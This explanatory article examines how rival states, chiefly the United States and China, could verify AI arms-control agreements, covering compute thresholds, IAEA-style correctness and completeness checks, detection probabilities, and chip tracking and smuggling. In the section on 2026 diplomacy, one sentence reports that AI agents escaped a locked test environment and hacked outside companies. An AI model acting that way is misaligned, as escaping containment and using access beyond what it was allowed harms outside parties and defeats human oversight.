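# Verification problems in AI arms-control agreements between rival states

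## What an AI arms-control agreement would limit, and what it means to verify one

An AI arms-control agreement would be a treaty or less formal arrangement in which states promise one another to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence. None exists, but researchers have proposed several, chiefly with the United States and China in mind, because most of the leading work happens in those two countries and neither is likely to stop while the other continues. The proposals range from a requirement to announce large projects to a ban lasting decades. Under any of them, each government would want evidence that the other was complying, and much of that evidence would have to come from computer chips, the data centers that house them and the computations they run.

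### How chips produce a model

An AI model is stored as a file containing a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training sets their values. The developer shows the model an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Each step is mostly multiplication and addition, but the total amount of arithmetic is so large that ordinary processors would take too long. Developers therefore use specialised AI chips, which do many multiplications at once, and link thousands of them in a data centre that supplies electricity, cooling and fast networking. A training run is one such job from start to finish. Developers usually follow it with further training, called post-training, which makes the model better at following instructions or working through long problems. Inference means running the finished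 model to get answers. It leaves the weights unchanged and can use the same chips as training.

The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one piece of arithmetic. Totals are written as powers of ten, so 10²⁴ FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10²⁵ is ten times as much. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert their capacity to H100-equivalents, named after a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. One H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common format for training. "Compute" can mean either the capacity of the chips or the total calculation that a run uses.

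The reason to regulate compute, rather than the algorithms and data that also improve a model, is mostly practical. Algorithms and data are information that a person can carry across a border on a drive or, for some ideas, in their head, whereas compute requires physical chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that limits on compute are checkable because AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier development takes thousands of them, and only a few companies occupy the key points of the supply chain. Their paper contains a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all mental work, would probably cause human extinction if built with present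 methods.

Compute is a proxy for what a model can do, but the relationship between the two changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. If that pace held, a level that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to reach today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. A fixed compute limit would therefore permit more capable models every year, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

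Scher and colleagues want the limit to apply at the training stage, before a dangerous model exists. Once it exists, its weights are a file that anyone with access can copy, and an agreement would have to control inference as well.

### Kinds of agreement

The least restrictive arrangement is advance notice, in which each state tells the other before it begins a training run above some size. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1988 to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles. Advance notice doesn't prohibit any training runs, so a state gives up little by joining. If it discovers that its rival failed to announce a run, it learns something about the rival's honesty at fairly low risk to itself.

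A cap on training forbids runs above a threshold and allows smaller ones, perhaps under supervision. The rival then has to worry that a state will hide runs, split them up, or let them grow past their declared size. A halt to training goes further and permits only inference on existing models. Verifying a halt depends on telling training from inference on identical chips, though it sounds simpler than verifying a cap because any training would be a breach. A halt also needs a broad definition of training. The definition in the MIRI draft covers any process that optimises a model's weights, including fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new purpose, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward.

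A halt to chip production would act one step earlier, at the advanced chip factories, which are few and hard to hide. But the chips already in data centres would go on working, and a state could put them all to forbidden use the day it abandoned the agreement. Scher and colleagues discuss a more drastic version, in which states would decommission both the existing chips and the supply chain. A country that then changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others plenty of time to intervene. The researchers chose a more permissive design to keep today's AI services running, and they concede that they may have struck the wrong balance.

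Negotiators could combine these or adopt them in stages. The MIRI proposal has a version that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures and works up to the full treaty.

### The MIRI thresholds and looser ones

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Post-training would have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, which would also apply to further training of models that predate the treaty. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about four times the limit for a training run. The cap would therefore halt frontier development while still allowing small and specialised models.

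A second rule bars anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, roughly $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices, outside a monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they sit in the same place, if the links between their machines exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on the same job. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit.

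The hardware rule is meant to make the training rule enforceable. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Real runs seldom get much more than half the chips' rated speed, so four years is more realistic, and Scher and colleagues can fairly call an illegal run of that size infeasibly slow. The hardware rule does less to enforce the lower limits. At half speed, the same cluster would pass 10²² FLOP in about 15 days and the post-training ceiling of 10²³ FLOP in about five months.

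Other thresholds are much higher. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Both are domestic disclosure rules and forbid nothing by themselves. In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. The last column below gives the number of H100s, running at half their rated speed, needed to finish a training run of each size in 90 days.

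| Training compute (FLOP) | Where the threshold appears | Effect | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI draft | Approval and monitoring above this | 3 |
| 10²³ | MIRI draft, post-training | Ban above this | 26 |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft | Ban above this | 260 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Notification and extra duties | 2,600 |
| 10²⁶ | Biden order (revoked) | Reporting to the US government | 26,000 |
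| 10²⁷ | Aguirre's proposal | Ban above this | 260,000 |

A verifier enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ could ignore any hidden site with far fewer than 250,000 H100s, which would cost about $8 billion in chips alone at the price above. With a limit of 10²⁴, a hidden site with $8 million of chips matters. Stricter treaties are therefore harder to verify, and someone who doubts that states could find small sites has a reason to prefer a looser cap even if they share MIRI's fears. But a looser cap is only useful if the danger starts above it, and Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. They call their limits guesses and set them low because they think the mistake of setting them too high could not be undone.

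### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

People often use "monitoring", "verification" and "enforcement" interchangeably, but they mean different things. Monitoring means collecting evidence, such as a satellite photograph, an inspector's count of chips, or a record of what a machine ran last week. Verification means judging from that evidence whether a rival government is keeping the agreement. Two governments can reach different judgements from the same photograph because one may tolerate more doubt. Enforcement is the response when a government concludes that its rival has cheated. In the MIRI draft, it begins with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to unspecified measures to disrupt the offender's project.

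A state can do some monitoring without the other side's permission or help, using its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools. These are called national technical means, a phrase from the Cold War nuclear treaties. The MIRI definition includes cyber and signals intelligence. All other monitoring depends on cooperation. States declare their chips and sites, admit inspectors, or let the other side attach devices to the hardware. The verifier then has to judge whether the declared chips are doing only permitted work and whether any chips are undeclared.

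The MIRI draft uses both sorts. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, officials would track new ones from the factory, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. Inspectors could also carry out challenge inspections, which are visits to a site prompted by a suspected breach. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve these, and the draft requires consensus for all of the Council's proactive decisions. Either power could therefore apparently veto an inspection of its own sites, even though the drafters expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips.

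Verification works only if the original promise is specific enough to check. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine how broad aims of AI governance can become concrete, checkable claims. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, gives examples of such claims: that certain chips are running inference and no training, that the model on them is a particular one that passed agreed tests, or that a training run is following agreed code and data. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds equipment for such checks, so its confidence that they are possible should be discounted somewhat. Shih and colleagues are more reserved, describing the available mechanisms as unevenly mature and in need of further research and testing.

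### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but they had not agreed to any monitoring or to any limits on training or chip production.

The year's strongest push came from inside the industry. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the world might have to pace AI development so that society could adjust. A week later employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to support joint work with other countries on the technology and rules that would let governments "deliberately pace"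 automated AI development, meaning AI research carried out by AI systems. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they were asking for the means to slow down if that became necessary. Verification equipment would be an obvious part of those means, but the letter binds no government.

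In September, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI within a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, President Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington, where he and Trump agreed to establish a channel for reporting AI incidents and a standing dialogue, whose stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The two texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise match closely.

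The incident channel falls short of monitoring because each side would report its own accidents, and neither text gives the other side a way to discover unreported ones. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House had not defined an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. American officials were wary of anything stronger. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote in a statement quoted by Stan that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

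The next exchange was due in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports his remarks, adds that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Trump and Xi met on 19 November. It is unclear what happened to the planned exchange. Neither Bessent's later account of the meeting nor the Chinese one mentions a separate session of the dialogue or an exchange of testing methods.

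Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Elsewhere in the interview he spoke of "any military decisions", which is a far wider promise. In the Chinese readout, Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, but the readout contains no military pledge (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026, reproduced from the state news agency Xinhua). Neither account describes a way to check compliance, and it is hard to see what an outside observer could check, because the human involvement would take place inside each country's military command.

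In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with import duties and a tariff truce still to settle.

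## What a state would need to know about its rival

Most proposals for verification begin with a declaration. Suppose a state declares 40 large data centres and lists the work each one does. Inspectors from the rival state can visit any of them, count the chips and check that they are running the listed work. These visits would test whether the declaration is correct, but would do little to establish whether it is complete. The state could comply at all 40 sites and train a forbidden model at a forty-first that it left off the list, so its rival needs to know that the declaration is both correct and complete before it can rely on the agreement.

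The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from nuclear inspection. Under a system called safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not turning civilian uranium and plutonium into bombs. In a report to its board, the IAEA (2013) asserted both a right and an obligation to verify that states' declarations are correct and complete. Completeness became more important after 1991, when the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq. In 1995 its board reaffirmed that verification under the standard safeguards agreements should cover both, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021).

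### Splitting the problem into parts

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts an IAEA framework to large-scale AI. It divides correctness and completeness into two tasks each, and each of the four tasks corresponds to one way a state could cheat.

A state might lie in its declaration, saying it trained one model when it trained another. To detect this, the verifier has to establish what the chips actually did. The verifier also has to test the model, data and code against the rules, because a true declaration can describe a breach. For example, a developer might honestly list training data that includes prohibited biological sequences and hope that nobody notices.

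A declaration can be incomplete because a declared data centre did unreported work, or because the state has chips that it never declared. Those chips might be in a secret building, in part of a known data centre, or spread over many sites.

A verifier that could rule out all four would know that the state had complied. In practice, each check has some chance of failing, and a state that wants to cheat will look for the one most likely to fail. Suppose a regime would catch a false report about declared chips 95% of the time and a hidden data centre 40% of the time. Its real detection rate is about 40%, however good the other checks are. Baker and colleagues note two exceptions. The route least likely to be detected may be so expensive that a state prefers a riskier one, and a state could commit several small violations that only together amount to a serious one. To allow for the small violations,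 they suggest setting the limit for each task below the overall limit.

The weakest-link rule is a problem for much of the technical work on verification. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier record a fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The owner could later be required to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The paper explicitly excludes undeclared chips, which is a sensible division of labour, but even a perfect version of the scheme would not stop a state from using a hidden site.

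Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the problem into three tasks according to where the chips are: checking that monitored chips do no forbidden work, ensuring that new chips go into monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that a state has hidden. They build on a similar grouping in the MIRI draft treaty. The first task covers three of the four kinds of cheating that Baker and colleagues describe. The other two separate hidden chips into those still to be made and those already in the country.

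If a state could track every new chip, it would have to search its rival for hidden chips successfully only once, when the agreement began. Any hidden chips it missed would age and break down, and the rival could not secretly replace them. If some new chips escaped tracking, the state would have to keep searching indefinitely.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. A violation could then take place at a smaller hidden site, which is harder to find, while monitored chips would remain under observation. But they assume that each task has been carried out properly and do not address how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is a large part of the problem between rivals.

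### The facts on each side of the declaration

Six kinds of fact bear on these tasks, and each raises a question about correctness and another about completeness.

| Fact | Is the declaration correct? | Is it complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made | Does each factory's output match its report? | Is there an unreported factory or production line? |
| Chips held | Are the listed chips present and of the stated type? | Did the state keep older or smuggled chips off the list? |
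| Location | Is each chip still in its declared building? | Are there chips in other buildings? |
| Use | Did the chips do the declared work, and do the rules allow it? | Did the same chips do anything else? |
| Research under way | Do declared projects stay within the limits? | Is another team doing forbidden work? |
| People | Do the listed researchers work on what the state says? | What are the unlisted ones doing? |

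How much a state needs to know depends on the agreement. Verifying a halt to chip production mostly requires the facts in the first row. Verifying a cap on training requires at least the first four rows, and an agreement that also restricts research, as the MIRI draft does, requires all six. The verifier can also check these facts against one another. If a country made or imported a million chips and can account for only 900,000, after allowing for exports and scrap, the verifier has a reason to look for the rest.

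States would probably share some of these facts more readily than others. Baker and colleagues think it is less sensitive for a state to declare which data centres it owns than how it uses them, because a list of data centres gives a competitor little direct benefit, while a full account of what the data centres do would include model weights and algorithms. A rival could use the list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

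A verifier may need to know in detail how a rival uses its computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, includes safety tests, evaluation results and the purposes of inference among the things a party might have to prove. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that overall figures, such as a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and inference, reveal little about compliance with rules on such matters. This objection is weaker for a simple cap on training compute, because the cap limits the total itself. The verifier would still need some evidence that the reported total was true.

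Research and people are harder to count than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 possible mechanisms, some for finding covert projects and others for monitoring declared organisations, checking declared chips or limiting the spread of AI more broadly. People are also a source of evidence, because a covert programme needs engineers and any of them could reveal it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews among the sources that could make a state more confident that no secret development is taking place.

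### Why completeness is harder

An inspector checking a declaration knows where to go and what should be there, but someone looking for an undeclared site has to consider the whole country and can never finish the search. The IAEA's most favourable verdict on a state, called the broader conclusion, reflects this. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, it rests partly on a finding of "no indications of undeclared nuclear material or activities" in the state as a whole. The strength of that finding depends on how likely the agency was to notice such an indication.

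The agency often can't get that far. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and more places. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 of them. For 61, it could say only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether anything was undeclared. This doesn't make those states suspects, but it does mean that an agency with decades of experience could not confirm that declarations were complete in almost half of the states that had granted it this wider access.

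Inspectors checking an AI agreement would lack some of the physical evidence available to nuclear inspectors. Work with uranium can leave traces in the surroundings, so IAEA teams take environmental samples. A chip that was used to train a forbidden model is physically much the same as one used only to answer customers' questions.

Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an agreement under which the United States and China slow AI development. The group estimates with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving Washington unambiguous evidence (quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, 2026). The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. The group says that many of its own members had different intuitions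 about covert projects, so the range is best read as an informed guess.

### What a year without detection proves

Finding nothing is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. Let p be the probability, before monitoring starts, that the rival has a hidden programme, and let d be the chance that monitors would find such a programme within a year. After a year in which they find nothing, the probability is

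p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

A state might start with a prior of 20% that its rival has a hidden programme, and a 70% chance of detecting one each year. Out of 100 such rivals, 20 would have a hidden programme, and the monitors would find 14 of them in the first year. Six of the remaining 86 would still be cheating, so the probability that a rival with a clean record is cheating falls from 20% to about 7%. If the monitors find 70% of those six in the second year, fewer than two cheaters remain among about 82 rivals, and the probability falls to about 2%.

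The first of those results is sound if the inputs are. The second also assumes that a programme that escaped in the first year again faces a 70% chance of discovery in the next. That is doubtful, because the six that escaped are the ones whose concealment worked against these monitors. If the state has found a building that satellites can't distinguish from its neighbours, another year of the same photographs will not help much. In the extreme case, where whatever defeated the monitors once will always defeat them, the probability stays at 7% no matter how many clean years pass. If the programmes that escaped had a 20% chance of discovery in the second year, the probability would fall only to 5.7% after a second clean year.

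New kinds of evidence are therefore more useful than more evidence of the same kind. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for this reason: security features in the chips, two types of external monitoring device, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They call the layers "largely independent". That seems fair for sensors and whistleblowers, which fail for different reasons, but it is less convincing for whistleblowers and interviews, since a state that keeps its engineers loyal or frightened may defeat both.

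Two governments could agree about how well the monitors work and still disagree about whether to stay in the treaty, because they began with different estimates of the chance that the rival is cheating. With the same 70% detection rate, a government that starts out 60% sure of cheating would still think it 31% likely after a year in which the monitors find no violation. After a second such year, with a new and independent chance of detection, its estimate would fall to 12%.

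Nobody has measured the detection rate for hidden AI programmes, and the nuclear figures don't easily apply to them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses an IAEA modelling standard of about 90% for detecting significant diversions of material, and infers that inspectors would miss about 10% of undeclared enrichment. That inference is questionable because the standard covers material inspectors have already counted, and they may not know that a secret enrichment plant exists. The calculation above also leaves out false alarms and the possibility that a rival with no hidden programme will start one in the second year.

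### How large a violation, and how soon

No regime can catch every breach, so negotiators have to decide how large a breach matters and how quickly monitors must find it. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded". It is 8 kilograms of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Part of the agency's inspection goal is to be able to conclude that nobody diverted that much or more from a facility during an accounting period.

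The time goal depends on how quickly a state could turn the stolen material into metal parts for a weapon. The glossary's estimates are 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and three to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary plants and made the other parts of the bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes IAEA guidance that, in those circumstances, detection time should roughly match conversion time. Inspectors may take longer to detect missing material at declared sites if the agency has concluded that the state has no undeclared activities.

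In an AI agreement, a significant violation could be a training run above the threshold. The counterpart of conversion time would be the time the available chips need to finish that run. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, 1,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. With 100,000 chips, a state could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time.

| H100s in use | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ | Time to 10²⁷ |
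|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |

Under the MIRI limit of 10²⁴, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could complete a dozen illegal runs between annual inspections. The table also shows that a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could break the limit in an afternoon and evening, so monitoring there would have to be more or less continuous. Monitors would have to find a run early enough for someone to act before it finished, because once it had, the state could copy the weights and move them elsewhere.

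A limit on processing speed would guarantee some warning. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that combine a ban on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP with a cap on speed. One sets the cap at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, so a single system would need at least 116 days to reach the banned total. The other sets it at 10¹⁹, which raises the minimum to more than three years. Both guarantees fail if a state can secretly link several systems.

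The analogy with plutonium is weakest on quantity. Physics sets the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb within fairly narrow limits, while the compute needed for a dangerous model is unknown and falling. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the rate the MIRI drafters cite, a level of ability that takes 1,000 chips 29 days to reach this year would take the same chips less than 10 days next year. Baker and colleagues accept that no regime could hold back a fixed level of ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while states prepare defences against abilities that will later be easy to obtain.

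Their relatively hopeful findings also apply only to large violations, which they define as using thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the MIRI limit. So even if states could verify rules at that scale, they might not be able to verify a treaty with a much lower threshold.

### Testing a declaration in South Africa

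South Africa gave inspectors an unusual chance to test whether a declaration was complete. It built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, then dismantled them in secret. In September 1991 it signed a safeguards agreement, and the following month it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material and facilities. The agency's member states asked it to check whether the inventory was complete.

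The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how inspectors checked whether the country's nuclear inventory was complete. They audited operating records going back to the 1970s, including electricity use at the plant that had made highly enriched uranium. They calculated how much uranium-235 had gone into each enrichment plant and compared it with the amount that had come out. They also visited sites, including some they had chosen themselves, and took environmental samples. The uranium-235 figures for both enrichment plants showed apparent discrepancies, which the team thought might be due to poor measurement. The team reported "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

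Six months later, in March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme. Olli Heinonen notes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014) that neither the original inventory nor the agency's 1992 report had mentioned it. The inspectors had not listed the main weapons facility among the places they visited, though it was about 15 kilometres from the nuclear centre they had toured. They had also visited a military range in the Kalahari desert and found no evidence of nuclear testing there, although South Africa had dug two shafts at the range in the 1970s for underground tests.

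The 1992 finding may have been right about the material. After the disclosure, inspectors went through many thousands of records, and the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that they greatly reduced the discrepancy at the plant that had made the weapons uranium. They judged the plant's possible output consistent with the declared amount, and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had gone back to the civilian authority and was under safeguards when the agreement took effect. But the records were incomplete, because South Africa had destroyed most of the classified documents by the day before the announcement and had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices.

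An AI verifier could attempt a similar balance by comparing the work that known chips could have done with the work their owner declared, but it would have the same difficulty telling poor measurement from cheating. If the owner of 100,000 H100s said they had run at 40% of their rated speed when they had really run at 50%, the undeclared work would be enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP about every 28 hours.

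South Africa's government also wanted the inspectors to succeed. It had already given up its weapons, and it opened every site the team asked to see. The IAEA's bulletin contrasts it with North Korea, which cooperated at first and then much less as problems surfaced, so the agency could not conclude whether it had declared everything. A state with a live covert programme would have more reason to behave like North Korea. Even in South Africa, the work was slow. Heinonen notes that the country first received the IAEA's broader conclusion in the statement for 2010, 19 years after it signed the agreement.

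## Counting the chips: production, existing stock and smuggling

AI chips should be easier to account for than the uranium that inspectors had to measure in South Africa. Uranium moves through a plant as gas, powder and metal, and some of it sticks to the pipes. Each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number, so a verifier could in principle list every chip that leaves the factory and later check the list against the machines in a data centre. No such public list exists. The best public figures are estimates from company accounts, and smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China.

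### From the factory to the data centre

To make an AI chip, a lithography machine uses ultraviolet light to print a pattern on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. A chip factory, or fab, builds up the circuits layer by layer and then cuts the wafer into separate processors. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors. Three other firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside each processor and feeds it data. A packaging plant joins processor and memory into a finished unit, a step that TSMC also dominates. The unit then goes to a server maker, and the server may pass through a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data centre.

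| Step | What a verifier could count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines delivered and running | The same machine can print other kinds of chip |
| Fabrication | Wafers started, working processors cut from them | The share that work varies, so wafers give only a range |
| Memory | Stacks sold to each packaging plant | Other products use the same memory |
| Packaging and testing | Finished units, by serial number | The verifier needs access to every plant |
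| Server assembly | Units received against servers shipped | Shipments scatter to many buyers |
| Distribution and resale | Invoices and customs records | The named buyer may be a front |
| Data centre | Installed units, by serial number | The verifier must know that the site exists |

The best place to count chips is probably at packaging and testing, because few plants do this work and it is where each chip first becomes a finished object. Memory deliveries provide a cross-check. If each chip needs six stacks of memory, and a plant received six million stacks but reported only 800,000 finished chips, 1.2 million stacks would be unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration of suppliers makes it feasible to track every new AI chip into a monitored facility. If tracking failed, states could halt production at the same few plants. They also think nobody can now build a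 covert fab for frontier chips, because such a plant would be too large and complex. That could change as the compute needed for a violation falls, but they expect a covert fab to remain easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

Inspectors could count every chip a factory makes and still attribute some to the wrong owner. Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend line of AI chips, allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. TSMC could have known exactly how many chips it had made without knowing that these were for Huawei.

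Chips are harder to track after they leave the factory. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), points out that chip designers often don't sell to the final user, and that every transaction along the way gives smugglers an opening. The buyer's address doesn't help much either. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners.

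A government can create a counting point where the trade lacks one. When the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, it required each shipment from Taiwan to go through an American testing laboratory first so that it could collect a 25% tariff. This also lets someone in the United States count every legal H200 bound for China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the controls will depend more on audits after the chips arrive, when the United States has little leverage.

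### China's own factories

Chinese fabs are the main gap in the argument from concentration, though their output is still fairly small. The H200 policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million chips. The Institute for Security and Technology puts this at more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese fabs were expected to make in 2026, which implies fewer than 500,000. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. The article argues for keeping export controls, and a low figure for Chinese output supports that argument, but the two estimates are roughly compatible. Equipment is part of the reason output is low. CSET finds from 2025 data that Chinese toolmakers are steadily gaining market share in fabrication equipment,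 but lithography remains one of their weakest areas.

Even a small output can matter greatly to a verifier. If Washington's estimate of a 500,000-chip output were wrong by 10%, the error would be 50,000 chips. If each were as fast as an H100, together they could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty, in about 14 hours. The United States can put pressure on TSMC, ASML and the memory makers, but it has little leverage over a Chinese fab and would need inspectors inside it. Beijing would worry about foreign production, since most of the world's production is in countries friendlier to Washington.

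### The balance equation

Nuclear inspectors check a plant's stock with a simple sum, and a chip verifier could apply the same sum to a country:

expected closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrap

The verifier counts the chips and subtracts the count from the expected number. Nuclear inspectors call this kind of difference "material unaccounted for". A large positive difference means chips are missing.

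Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, according to press reporting quoted in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The roughly 50,000 chips unaccounted for are grounds for an investigation but don't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's calculations allow for the possibility that none of them went to China.

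For a whole country the errors in each term add up. Suppose a state starts the year with 10 million chips, adds 5 million and ends with 15 million, and that each figure has a standard error of 1%. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(100,000² + 50,000² + 150,000²) ≈ 187,000 chips.

An honest state would show a discrepancy larger than that, in either direction, about one year in three. The verifier would need to find roughly 370,000 chips missing to be 95% confident that the gap was not just measurement error.

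Serial numbers would remove most of this error, because inspectors could match individual chips instead of estimating totals. Scrap and the opening stock would remain problems. If 3% of chips failed each year, a state with 10 million could write off 300,000 and keep some that still worked, unless inspectors saw the failed chips. A chip that a state leaves out of its first declaration never enters the equation, so the accounts will balance every year afterwards. The verifier can find such a chip only by comparing the declaration with older records, such as the sales ledgers of the companies that made and sold it.

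### What is known about the existing stock

Epoch AI has made the fullest public attempt at a baseline count of existing chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch's 2026 figures put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners.

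Koopmanschap and Barten call these "chips", but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI elsewhere equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million. The number of physical chips is smaller because newer models count as more than one H100-equivalent each. Google's TPUv7, for instance, counts as about 2.3 under the method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which compares how many 8-bit operations each chip can perform.

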